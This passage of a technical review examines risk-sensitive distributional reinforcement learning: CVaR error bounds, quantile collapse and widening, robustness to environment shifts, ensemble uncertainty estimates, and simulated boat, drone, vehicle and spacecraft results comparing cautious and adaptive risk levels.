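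$$\left|\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha e(\tau)\,d\tau\right| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\int_0^\alpha 1\,d\tau}\,\sqrt{\int_0^\alpha e(\tau)^2\,d\tau} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\alpha}\;\delta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

The second step holds because the squared error in the tail cannot exceed the squared error over the whole distribution. Keswani and colleagues state the result for costs, where bad outcomes lie in the upper tail, but the same argument applies to the lower tail.

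With $\delta = 1$, the bound is 1 for the mean, 3.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$. A critic reaches the last bound if its quantiles are off by 10 in the worst 1 percent and exact everywhere else. Then $\delta$ is 1 and the mean is off by only 0.1, but the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is off by 10. If the critic is instead off by 1 at every quantile, $\delta$ is also 1, but the CVaR is off by only 1 at every level. The same $\delta$ can therefore be harmless or serious for a cautious agent, depending on which quantiles are wrong.

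The bound suggests training with a stricter cost limit than the safety constraint requires. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.01$ with $\delta = 1$, the designer would set the limit to 15. With $\delta = 2.5$, the limit would be 0. Keswani and colleagues did not tighten the limit in their experiments, because calculating $\delta$ requires the true distribution. They took the critic's low training loss as a sign that $\delta$ was small, and they used $\alpha = 0.5$, where the bound is only $1.4\,\delta$.

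A low training loss is weak evidence that the learned tail is accurate, because it only shows that the critic's predictions are close to targets that are partly built from its own predictions for the next state. Comparing the predicted quantiles with the returns of finished episodes is a more direct check, but it takes many episodes to check the worst 1 percent.

### How the learned spread can collapse

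Some errors in the tail remain even with more data. A set of statistics is *Bellman-closed* if its values after a Bellman update depend only on the reward and the same statistics for the next states. The mean has this property, but a finite set of quantiles generally does not. For example, a critic that stores only the median does not have enough information to update it exactly.

Suppose the next state is X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6. X always returns 0, and the median return of Y is 10. If Y always returns 10, the combined return is 10 with probability 0.6, so its median is 10. But if Y returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its median is still 10, while the combined return is 0 with probability 0.64 and so has a median of 0. The stored medians are the same in both cases, so no rule can compute the correct combined median from them alone. Storing more quantiles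 reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

Most implementations add to the problem by smoothing the quantile loss. They square errors below a threshold, which pulls each estimate from the quantile towards the mean. Suppose the final reward is −1 or 1 with equal probability, there is no discounting, and the threshold is so large that the loss squares every error. The true 10 percent quantile is then −1 in every state before the reward. In the last state, the estimate $\theta$ settles where $0.1\,(1-\theta) = 0.9\,(\theta+1)$, which gives −0.8. One state earlier, the critic learns from the last state's compressed estimates and arrives at −0.5, and one state before that at −0.33. The mean stays at 0 throughout, so the error would not affect an agent that acts on averages.

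The threshold is often small compared with the returns, which limits this effect. But Hoel and colleagues used a threshold of 10 in their driving experiments. This was the same size as the reward for crossing and the penalty for a collision, so the loss would have squared many of the critic's errors.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in a chain of four states, numbered 0 to 3. The agent has one action, which always leads to the next state, and only the last state gives a reward. The reward comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. Apart from discounting, every state should have this two-peaked return distribution. The implicit quantile network's estimate for state 0 was clearly too narrow, although the paper shows this only in a plot.

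Without discounting, the true CVaR in this chain is 0 at $\alpha = 1$ and about −3.4 at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the learned distribution collapsed completely to its mean, the critic would give 0 at both levels. Lowering $\alpha$ would then not change how the agent ranks its actions.

### Widening the spread

To counter the collapse, Zhang and colleagues change the target for each quantile. They look for the estimate that does best against the least favourable distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the target samples. The solution is the ordinary quantile plus a shift, which in the simplest version is

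$$\Delta(\tau) = \varepsilon\,(2\tau - 1).$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the 10 percent quantile moves down by 0.8 and the 90 percent quantile moves up by 0.8. The shifts cancel over the whole distribution, so the mean does not change. The CVaR at level $\alpha$ falls by $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)$ in a single update, so it falls further at more cautious levels, where $\alpha$ is smaller.

Most of their experiments used another version. Its exact formula grows without limit near fractions 0 and 1, so they replaced it with a bounded one. As printed, the bounded formula has the opposite sign from the exact one. Adding it to the target, as the printed loss does, would narrow the distribution, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

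The shift depends on $\varepsilon$, which the designer chooses, and not on how much spread the critic has lost. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the predicted tails would be worse than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce $\varepsilon$ during training, from about 0.67 to 0.05 over three million steps with their navigation settings.

The method was tested on a simulated boat that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles and eight vortices. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, each tested on 500 episodes, and is given with the standard deviation between runs. The adaptive versions lower $\alpha$ near obstacles, and the others choose actions by their mean return.

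| Agent | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return distribution | 67.2 ± 4.8% | 32.7 ± 4.8% | 0.0 ± 0.1% |
| Implicit quantile network | 64.8 ± 22.7% | 21.9 ± 9.5% | 13.3 ± 29.5% |
| Implicit quantile network, adaptive | 71.0 ± 23.4% | 15.4 ± 6.1% | 13.5 ± 29.1% |
| With widened spread | 83.2 ± 1.2% | 16.5 ± 1.1% | 0.3 ± 0.3% |
| With widened spread, adaptive | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 14.2 ± 2.0% | 0.2 ± 0.3% |

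The timeout figures for the standard network imply that one of its five runs failed, timing out in about two thirds of its episodes. Given the reported averages and deviations, the other four runs must have averaged 72 to 75 percent successes and 25 to 27 percent collisions. The corrected network therefore did better than the standard one even when the failed run is excluded.

These results do not show that the corrected network's tail was more accurate. Most of the gain appears in agents that act on the mean, which the correction is supposed to leave unchanged. Lowering $\alpha$ near obstacles reduced the collision rate by 2.3 percentage points with the corrected network, compared with 6.5 points with the standard one. The two networks may also have differed in their loss, since the corrected network used the unsmoothed loss by default. When Zhang and colleagues tested the correction with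 both losses on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the smoothed version scored only slightly lower, and both beat the standard network. The simplest version of the shift, given above, did worse than the default on that game.

### Quantiles in the wrong order

A critic's quantiles can also cross, so that a higher fraction has a lower value. Suppose a fixed-quantile critic predicts the right ten returns for the delivery robot's route A, but puts the −20 third instead of first. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot uses only the first value and scores the route at 10. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it averages the first three and gets the correct score of 0. Route B scores 5, so the robot switches from the safe route to the risky one when $\alpha$ is lowered from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the lower setting is meant to make it more cautious.

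Sorting the ten values before averaging fixes this. Sorting does not help an implicit quantile network at $\alpha = 0.1$, because the network computes values only at fractions below 0.1 and never produces the misplaced value. Such a critic needs a structure that prevents quantiles from crossing, like the one Yoo and colleagues built.

### How much data the quantiles need

*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies how the error depends on the number of samples $n$ per state-action pair and the number of quantiles $m$. It considers a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions, and uses a table instead of a neural network.

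The answer depends on how likely extreme rewards are. If the probability density of the reward stays above some positive minimum throughout its range, the error in every quantile shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of $m$. If the density falls steadily to zero at both ends of the range, the root mean squared error over all quantiles still shrinks at this rate, but the error in the worst single quantile can grow with $\sqrt{m}$, so going from 25 quantiles to 100 could double it. Cheng and Zhang constructed a two-state problem in which this growth occurs, apart from logarithmic factors, and the lowest quantile is the hard one to estimate. They also proved that no other estimator avoids this growth when $n$ is large.

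The root mean squared error is the $\delta$ in Keswani and colleagues' bound. Together, the two results show that the CVaR error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so dividing the risk level $\alpha$ by ten requires ten times as much data for the same guarantee.

For this guarantee, Cheng and Zhang measure the distance to the best answer the method could reach with $m$ quantiles and unlimited data. That answer can differ from the true return distribution because quantiles are not Bellman-closed. The theory also assumes that rewards vary continuously, which excludes a fixed collision penalty.

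### When the world differs from training

Even an exact critic describes only the world it learned in. CVaR offers some protection against changes because, as explained at the start, it equals the worst average return when each outcome may become up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

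This is the *dual form* of CVaR, in which $\xi$ is the factor that multiplies each outcome's probability. The worst-case $\xi$ applies the largest allowed factor, $1/\alpha$, to the worst outcomes until their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the worst fraction $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, an outcome can become up to four times as likely, but outcomes that were impossible in training stay impossible at every risk level.

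The guarantee applies to the average return in the changed world. An operator who wants to cover the worst tenth of outcomes in a world where any outcome may be twice as likely would need the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1 \times 1/2 = 0.05$.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this to whole episodes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They imagine an adversary who changes the transition probabilities at every step by multiplying them by chosen factors. If the factors along any possible episode multiply to at most $1/\alpha$, the worst average cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost. Hau and colleagues later showed that the paper's method of finding the best policy can fail, but this equality does not depend on that method.

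Because the product is limited, the adversary has to divide a fixed budget over the episode. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it can make one transition four times as likely or two transitions twice as likely. If it spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps, it can make each transition only 1.4 percent more likely. Static CVaR is therefore better suited to a few unlucky events than to a lasting change. Suppose a robot slips on 5 percent of its steps in training and on 10 percent after its wheels wear down. A 100-step episode with ten slips becomes about eight times as likely, which is more than the factor of four allowed at $\alpha = 0.25$.

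Chow and colleagues point out that nested risk corresponds to an adversary who can make the worst allowed change at every step, with no budget shared across steps. A nested level of 0.5 would cover the doubled slip rate, but it would also make the policy much more cautious, as described earlier.

They tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. They computed the policies for one map and tested them on maps where each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs, the policy that minimized average cost failed more than 120 times, and the cautious policy, computed for $\alpha = 0.11$, failed 5 times. The cost of the cautious policy's successful runs was only 4 percent higher. The theorem does not explain this gain in safety, because an obstacle that moves into a free cell makes a collision possible where its probability had been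 zero. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept the robot away from obstacles.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved a different bound, which does cover events that never happened in training. If $J$ is the policy's mean return in the training world and $\hat J$ its mean return in the changed one, then

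$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\big(\max_s V(s) - \min_s V(s)\big).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the mean return from state $s$ in training, and $D$ is the largest change in the probability of any event after a single action. A policy is less vulnerable to these changes if $V$ differs little between its best and worst states. But the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 0.01$, it allows a loss of almost twice the gap in $V$ between the best and worst states.

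Ying and colleagues use CVaR as a substitute for the value of the worst state, which is hard to estimate. CVaR itself does not appear in this bound. Their algorithm takes PPO, the method used to train the walking robot described earlier, and adds a lower limit on the CVaR of the return.

Simulated robots were trained at a standard body mass and tested with lighter and heavier bodies. All methods earned less reward as the mass moved away from the standard, and the new method generally earned the most, especially with the "Swimmer" and "Hopper" robots. But it was already ahead with these robots at the standard mass, where it earned 182.5 with Swimmer, compared with 122.0 for ordinary PPO. An older CVaR method lost little when the mass changed, but only because it had learned so little to begin with. The risk level was the same throughout, so the tests do not show whether a more cautious setting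 would have helped.

### What the critic does not know

A critic's confident prediction may only reflect a lack of data, as in the example of ten lucky trips on route A. Training several critics on different data can help reveal this, because their predictions should be similar where they have plenty of data and differ elsewhere.

In their *ensemble quantile networks* method, Hoel and colleagues train ten implicit quantile networks on the same simulated driving. Each network stores each step with probability one half, so the networks learn from different data. Each also adds to its prediction the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. The first network learns to compensate for this output in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, so the ten predictions differ more when the situation is unfamiliar.

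The agent calculates two standard deviations for the action it prefers. The first measures randomness in the return. The agent averages the ten networks' predictions at each quantile, then takes the standard deviation across quantiles. The second measures the agent's ignorance, and is the standard deviation of the ten networks' mean predicted returns. If all ten networks predict a return of −10 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, the first measure is 6 and the second is 0. If five networks predict a return of 10 with certainty and the other five predict −10 with certainty, the first is 0 and the second is 10.

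When either measure exceeds its threshold, a backup rule stops the vehicle before the junction. If it is too late to stop, the vehicle still follows the agent's choice. The table shows results in the same kind of dense traffic used in training, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Randomness threshold | Ignorance threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
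| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the ignorance threshold removed the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds to the crossing time. Removing them with the randomness threshold alone added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ.

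They then raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. Collisions rose sharply without an ignorance threshold but not with a strict one, although with the strict threshold more episodes ended with the vehicle still waiting.

In earlier tests with an ensemble that did not learn distributions, the number of networks and the weight of the random outputs made little difference in familiar traffic but affected how well the ensemble detected the faster cars. An ensemble can therefore perform well under training conditions and still fail to recognise unfamiliar conditions. Training also took 96 hours, four times as long as for a single quantile network.

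An operator can change both thresholds after training, which gives another way to adjust caution if a safe backup action exists. But the ignorance measure compares only mean returns. If five of the ten networks predict route A's returns and the other five predict a guaranteed return of 7, all ten predict a mean of 7 and the measure is 0. Yet the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −20 for the first five networks and 7 for the others. The spread of the networks' CVaRs would be a more relevant warning for a cautious agent.

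## Does a more cautious setting make the agent safer?

A lower risk level can make an agent fail more often. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (November 2026) provides the clearest example. Its trained simulated boat reached its goal in 93 percent of easy runs when it acted on the mean return, but in only 31 percent at $\alpha = 0.25$.

### A boat that failed when cautious

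The task is boat navigation, which Zhang and colleagues also used. The boat's sonar detects obstacles up to about 10 metres ahead, but the boat cannot sense vortices, whirling currents that push it off course. The easy level has 4 vortices and 6 obstacles, the medium level 6 and 8, and the hard level 8 and 10. At each level, the researchers tested every agent on three sets of 50 random layouts.

They trained an implicit quantile network to maximize the mean return and changed $\alpha$ only for the tests.

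| Risk level α | Success, easy | Success, hard | Time, successful easy runs | Energy, successful easy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 73.3% | 34.9 s | 98.7 |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% | 35.4 s | 93.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 68.6 s | 82.0 |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% | 83.1 s | 76.4 |

A simpler agent that learned no return distribution succeeded in 87.3 percent of easy runs and 66.7 percent of hard ones, better than the network did at $\alpha = 0.5$ or below. Only 1.3 percent of the easy runs at $\alpha = 0.25$ timed out. In nearly all the other failures, the boat hit an obstacle or left the permitted area, both of which the study counts as collisions.

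The task's designers had counted them separately. In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023) also trained on the mean and lowered $\alpha$ afterwards, and they tested one network on 500 layouts with 8 vortices and 10 obstacles. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Risk level α | Success | Left the area | Collision or timeout |
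|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 roughly halved the failures in the last column, a difference of about four standard errors. But the boat left the area almost ten times as often. Lin and colleagues concluded that the boat was so conservative that it moved far away to avoid any risk. It was probably safer if there is open water outside the boundary, but not if there are rocks or a shipping lane.

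The two studies also differ in how cautious the boat could be before its performance suffered. At $\alpha = 0.25$ on the hard level, Lin and colleagues' network succeeded in 60 percent of runs and the later study's network in 17 percent. Lin and colleagues picked their network at random from thirty they had trained, and the later paper gives no results for repeated training. The point at which more caution starts to do harm may therefore vary from one trained network to the next.

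### Possible causes

One likely cause is the reward. In Lin and colleagues' version, the boat loses 50 for a collision and 1 for every step. It gains 100 at the goal, plus 1 for every metre it moves closer, and loses 1 for every metre it moves away. Leaving the area carries no penalty, and crossing the boundary did not end training episodes. The critic therefore could not learn that leaving counts as a failure, so no risk level could make the boat avoid leaving on those grounds.

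Another possible cause is that the critic still predicts the returns of the policy it trained with. Suppose going through a gap leads to a collision and a return of −50 with probability 0.10, and otherwise gives a return of 80. Turning away for one step and then going through lowers the collision probability to 0.09 but reduces the return by 2 in either case. Going through immediately has the higher mean, 67 compared with 66.3, but turning away has the higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, 31.2 compared with 28, so the boat turns away at this setting. If it faces the same choice at the next step, it turns away again, and the current can carry it out of the area while this repeats. The critic predicts a delay of only one step each time, because the policy it trained with would then go through.

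The time and energy figures fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues measured energy as the total size of the boat's control commands. In the later study, successful boats at $\alpha = 0.25$ used about a third as much energy per second as those at $\alpha = 1$, as one would expect if they were mostly drifting. But these figures exclude the failed runs.

The 2026 study instead attributes the problem to the quantiles that CVaR discards. If the boat has at least a one-in-four chance of a collision whichever way it steers, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ covers only collisions, so an action that reaches the goal more often gets no credit for it.

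The cause may also be that the cautious boat enters situations that were rare in the critic's training, or that the critic learned the tail badly even in familiar situations. The boat results aren't enough to separate all these causes, because lowering $\alpha$ makes the agent rely more on the tail, ignore more quantiles and depart further from its training policy at the same time.

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested the tail of the learned return distribution separately in simplified Atari games. Prasad saved the game at selected states, forced one of the two actions with the highest predicted mean returns, and then let the agent continue with its usual mean-maximizing policy. He ran this 2,000 times per action. Because the critic predicts returns for this same policy, any error comes from the learned distribution and not from a change in behaviour.

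Prasad then took the states where a fixed-quantile critic predicted the strongest trade-offs between the two actions' risks. Among those where the simulations showed a clear difference in CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, he checked which action was really safer:

- In *Breakout*, the critic's CVaR picked the safer action in 81 percent of 27 states, compared with 44 percent for the mean.
- In *Seaquest*, it picked the safer action in only 34 percent of 35 states, compared with 63 percent for the mean.
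- In *Asterix*, both did about as well as a coin toss.

The same kind of critic chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time in a test corridor where every gamble was visible and of known size, so it can learn real risks when they are clear. The three games contained few real trade-offs of the kind the critic predicted, so most of its strongest predictions were false. Training at a cautious level did not help. When Prasad trained agents to maximize CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, 88 to 98 percent of their strongest predicted trade-offs proved false in simulation. He found nothing in the critic's output that a user could check to decide whether to trust its advice in a particular game.

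### Random weights in training, worst-case weights in use

The 2026 navigation study proposes a remedy called *preference-augmented implicit quantile networks* (PAIQN), which changes both the training and the scoring rule. During training, the agent scores an action by a weighted average of $K$ quantiles, $\sum_k w_k Z_{\tau_k}(s,a)$, with new random weights at each decision. The algorithm draws random shares $x_1, \dots, x_K$ that add up to 1 (from a Dirichlet distribution) and sets

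$$w_k = \frac{\max\{1+\Delta_t(Kx_k-1),\,0\}}{\sum_j \max\{1+\Delta_t(Kx_j-1),\,0\}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \frac{\Delta_0}{t^{\,1+\eta}},$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is a small positive number. While $\Delta_t$ is large, only quantiles with an above-average share get any real weight. These may be low or high, so the agent tries both cautious and bold preferences. Once $\Delta_t$ is at most 1, the formula simplifies to

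$$w_k = \frac{1-\Delta_t}{K} + \Delta_t x_k,$$

which approaches equal weights as $\Delta_t$ shrinks.

The algorithm also uses random weights to choose the next action in the critic's training targets, but it leaves the return distribution in those targets unweighted. The researchers proved that, under idealized conditions, the random weights add an error to the mean return that is at most proportional to $\Delta_t$ at each update, so the error vanishes over time. PAIQN therefore eventually learns the returns of a policy that maximizes the mean, as the ordinary network does.

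After training, the agent scores each action by the least favourable weights that stay close to equal ones:

$$Q_\rho(s,a) = \min_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_k w_k = 1,\ \ \sum_k w_k \log(K w_k) \le \rho.$$

Here $z_k$ is the predicted quantile $Z_{\tau_k}(s,a)$, and $K$ is 64. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all weights are equal. A radius of $\rho = 0$ therefore gives the mean, and a larger $\rho$ allows more weight on low returns.

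Unless $\rho$ is large enough to put all the weight on the lowest return, the worst weights have the form

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\lambda z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda z_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the weights are equal. Raising $\lambda$ moves weight towards low returns and increases the divergence, so only one value of $\lambda$ makes the divergence equal to $\rho$. To find it, the program doubles an upper limit until the divergence exceeds $\rho$, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. It does this separately for each action, which adds about 12 milliseconds of computation.

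The researchers used $\rho = 0.005$ for the boat. On the delivery robot's route A, this radius raises the weight of the bad outcome from 0.1 to about 0.13 and lowers the score from 7 to about 6.1, the same score as CVaR at $\alpha = 0.76$. For a normally distributed return, the equivalent $\alpha$ is about 0.95. The robust rule keeps all the quantiles, but at this radius it is far less cautious than CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$. Matching that level of caution on a normal distribution would take a $\rho$ of about 0.8, 160 times as large.

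### Did the remedy work?

The table shows how often the boat succeeded with PAIQN.

| Scoring rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 1) | 96.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 96.7% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 94.7% | 88.0% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| Robust rule, ρ = 0.005 | 97.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

PAIQN still worked at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the ordinary network failed badly. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it did even worse than the ordinary network, colliding or leaving the area in 88.0 percent of easy runs. The robust rule had the highest success rate at every difficulty level. It succeeded in 13 more of the 450 runs than acting on the mean did, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent. On the hard level, most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the new training, which raised the success rate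 from 73.3 to 82.7 percent. The robust rule raised it further to 86.7 percent.

It is unclear why the training helped. With the published settings, $\Delta_t$ falls below 1 after about 5,000 steps and below 0.1 after about 50,000. Lin and colleagues trained for three million steps and reduced the share of completely random actions from 100 to 5 percent over the first 300,000. If the new study used the same number of steps, the random weights had almost disappeared by the time the agent was choosing most of its own actions. They may have had more effect through the early training targets. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ordinary network five times on this task, the standard deviation of its success rate across runs was about 23 percentage points.

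The results also do not show that discarding quantiles caused the failure at $\alpha = 0.25$, because the robust rule both keeps all the quantiles and is much milder than that setting. Testing the rule at a radius near 0.8 would separate the effects of these two differences, but the paper gives test results for only one radius per task.

The second task used a simulated indoor drone with four distance sensors and up to 11 obstacles, tested on three sets of 100 layouts. The ordinary network, which trained with a random $\alpha$ in each episode, did best at $\alpha = 0.5$, succeeding in 70.2 percent of runs and colliding in 6.2 percent. PAIQN with the robust rule succeeded in 84.3 percent and collided in 7.0 percent. The radius in this task was only 0.0001, so the rule was almost the same as acting on the mean, which led to success in 84.0 percent of runs and collisions in 7.5 percent.

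The gain came from drones finishing the task more often, not from fewer collisions. With the ordinary network, 23.7 percent of runs ended in neither success nor collision, presumably because time ran out. With PAIQN, the figure was 8.7 percent.

All these results come from simulation. The researchers chose each radius on separate validation layouts and then kept it fixed. Since the two radii differ by a factor of 50, an operator would probably have to retune $\rho$ for a new task.

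### Where caution reduced failures

Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a spacecraft that inspects up to four satellites in 25 days. Some inspections are risky and fail with probability 0.15. A failure subtracts 8 points, and a success earns a bonus of 2.5. The planner scores each target by the mean return minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the return, where $\lambda$ is now the weight on risk. Abdin trained three agents for each value of $\lambda$ and tested them on the same 4,000 missions. A mission loss is a negative total return.

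| Planner | Mission losses | Mean return | Satellites inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (mean only) | 12.9% | 8.96 | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 10.0% | 7.84 | 2.77 |
| λ = 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.66 | 2.52 |
| Random choice of target | 13.1% | 7.01 | 2.47 |

Considered alone, a risky inspection of a satellite worth 2.5 points returns 3.05 on average, more than a safe inspection of an equally valuable one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the risky inspection's score falls to 0.9 and the planner prefers the safe one. The spacecraft can't improve its safety record by stopping early, because it has to continue as long as any target is within reach. The most cautious planner inspected fewer satellites, but this alone does not explain its lower loss rate, because the random planner inspected about as many and lost 13.1 percent of its missions.

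In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy to maximize the average CVaR predicted by several critics. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much these CVaRs differ, rather than from the spread of the mean returns. A separate safety filter adjusts the policy's actions, using constraints that depend on the estimated uncertainty. The researchers report better safety in simulation without a loss of traffic efficiency, but the filter makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the cautious policy.

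Both studies trained the agent at the cautious setting, whereas the boat's critic trained on the mean. This probably matters, but can't be the whole explanation. Bernhard and colleagues' car had fewer collisions when they switched it to $\alpha = 0.7$ only after training, and the DSAC ant failed at $\alpha = 0.1$ even though it had trained at that level. The change to 0.7 was mild, though, and the boat also lost little on the easy level at $\alpha = 0.75$.

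The tasks differ in two other ways. A car can wait before a junction, but a boat drifts with the current when its engine is off. The return also has to include every failure that matters. Abdin's planner loses points for every failed inspection, while the boat loses none for leaving the area.

### Refusing a task and doing it safely

An agent can reduce its failures by doing a task more safely or by not doing it. Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) give an example of the second in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*. They trained DSAC agents to control a simulated Cessna Citation II jet, then commanded a nose-up angle of 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The agent trained on the mean raised the nose further, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The cautious agent, trained with the Wang measure at $\eta = -0.5$, did not follow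 the command and kept climbing steadily, although this reduced its reward.

In ordinary manoeuvres, the cautious agents followed commands slightly more accurately than the others, so their caution did not make them generally reluctant. But Seres and colleagues show only one stall manoeuvre and give no failure rates. Refusing was clearly right in that manoeuvre because the command was impossible, and the same is true of the high step for the walking robot ANYmal. On the lower step, however, refusing meant giving up a task the robot could sometimes do.

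To tell refusal from safer performance, researchers need to report how many tasks the agent attempted and how many of those it failed. If leaving the area counts as a refusal, Lin and colleagues' boat failed in 22 percent of the remaining runs at $\alpha = 1$ and 15 percent at $\alpha = 0.25$. This suggests caution also made the boat safer when it stayed, unless it mainly left on the hardest layouts. Counting only runs that ended in success or collision, the indoor drone collided in 8.1 percent of runs when it used the ordinary network and 7.7 percent when it used PAIQN. By this measure the two were about equally safe, but PAIQN completed many more flights.

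## Can an agent choose its own risk level while it runs?

A program can set the risk level at each decision using the agent's measurements, such as its distance to the nearest obstacle. This might help an agent like the boat that left its area at $\alpha = 0.25$, which a fixed low level made cautious in open water as well as near obstacles. In navigation tests of trained agents, however, automatic levels have beaten the best fixed level by at most a few percentage points, and later tests often found no gain.

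### Distance to the nearest obstacle

For their boat, Lin and colleagues used the rule

$$\alpha = \min\{d/10,\ 1\},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and 10 metres is the sensor's range. The boat acts on the mean in open water, at $\alpha = 0.5$ when an obstacle is 5 metres away, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ when it is 1 metre away.

On the 500 hard layouts, the boat succeeded in 81 percent of runs with this rule, compared with 78 percent at the best fixed level and 76 percent when it acted on the mean return. The lead over the best fixed level is only about 1.2 standard errors. The rule mostly stopped the boat from drifting out of the area, which happened in 4 percent of runs, compared with 29 percent at a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.25. Collisions and timeouts together fell from 21 percent of runs on the mean to 15 percent with the rule.

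The rule needs accurate distances. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added sensor noise to a version of this task with 4 vortices and 6 obstacles (*Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*).

| Noise level | Success, mean | Success, distance rule | Timeouts, mean | Timeouts, distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 46% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 36% | 4% | 13% |
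| 0.6 | 37% | 31% | 6% | 9% |

The rule did not reduce collisions at any noise level. At the lowest noise level, successful trips took 274 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds on the mean. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise distorting the predicted returns. The rule itself may also contribute, because the smallest of many noisy readings is usually too small. If 11 sonar beams all measure a true distance of 8 metres with a standard error of 1 metre, the smallest reading averages 6.4 metres, so $\alpha$ is about 0.64 instead of 0.8.

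### The spread of the predicted returns

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, set the level from the critic's own predictions. Their drone weighs 27.5 grams and detects obstacles with four laser beams, up to 4 metres away. They trained an implicit quantile network with a random $\alpha$ in each episode. In flight, a program measures the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns for the chosen action,

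$$V_t = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\big(z_i - z_{N/2}\big)^2,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the predicted quantiles in ascending order and $z_{N/2}$ is the median. It then updates two weights and computes the level:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta\,(V_t - V_{t-1}), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \eta\,(V_t - V_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{e^{w_1}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ is 0.5. When the spread grows, $\alpha$ falls, but never below 0.1.

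The changes in $V_t$ add up to the total change since the start, so the risk level depends only on how far the spread has moved from its starting value. If that value is the spread at take-off, a drone that takes off in a dangerous place starts near $\alpha = 1$ and becomes more cautious only if the spread grows further. Using the same baseline for every flight would avoid this.

The table shows simulated flights through 100 layouts with 12 obstacles.

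| Risk level | Success | Collision | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Automatic | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

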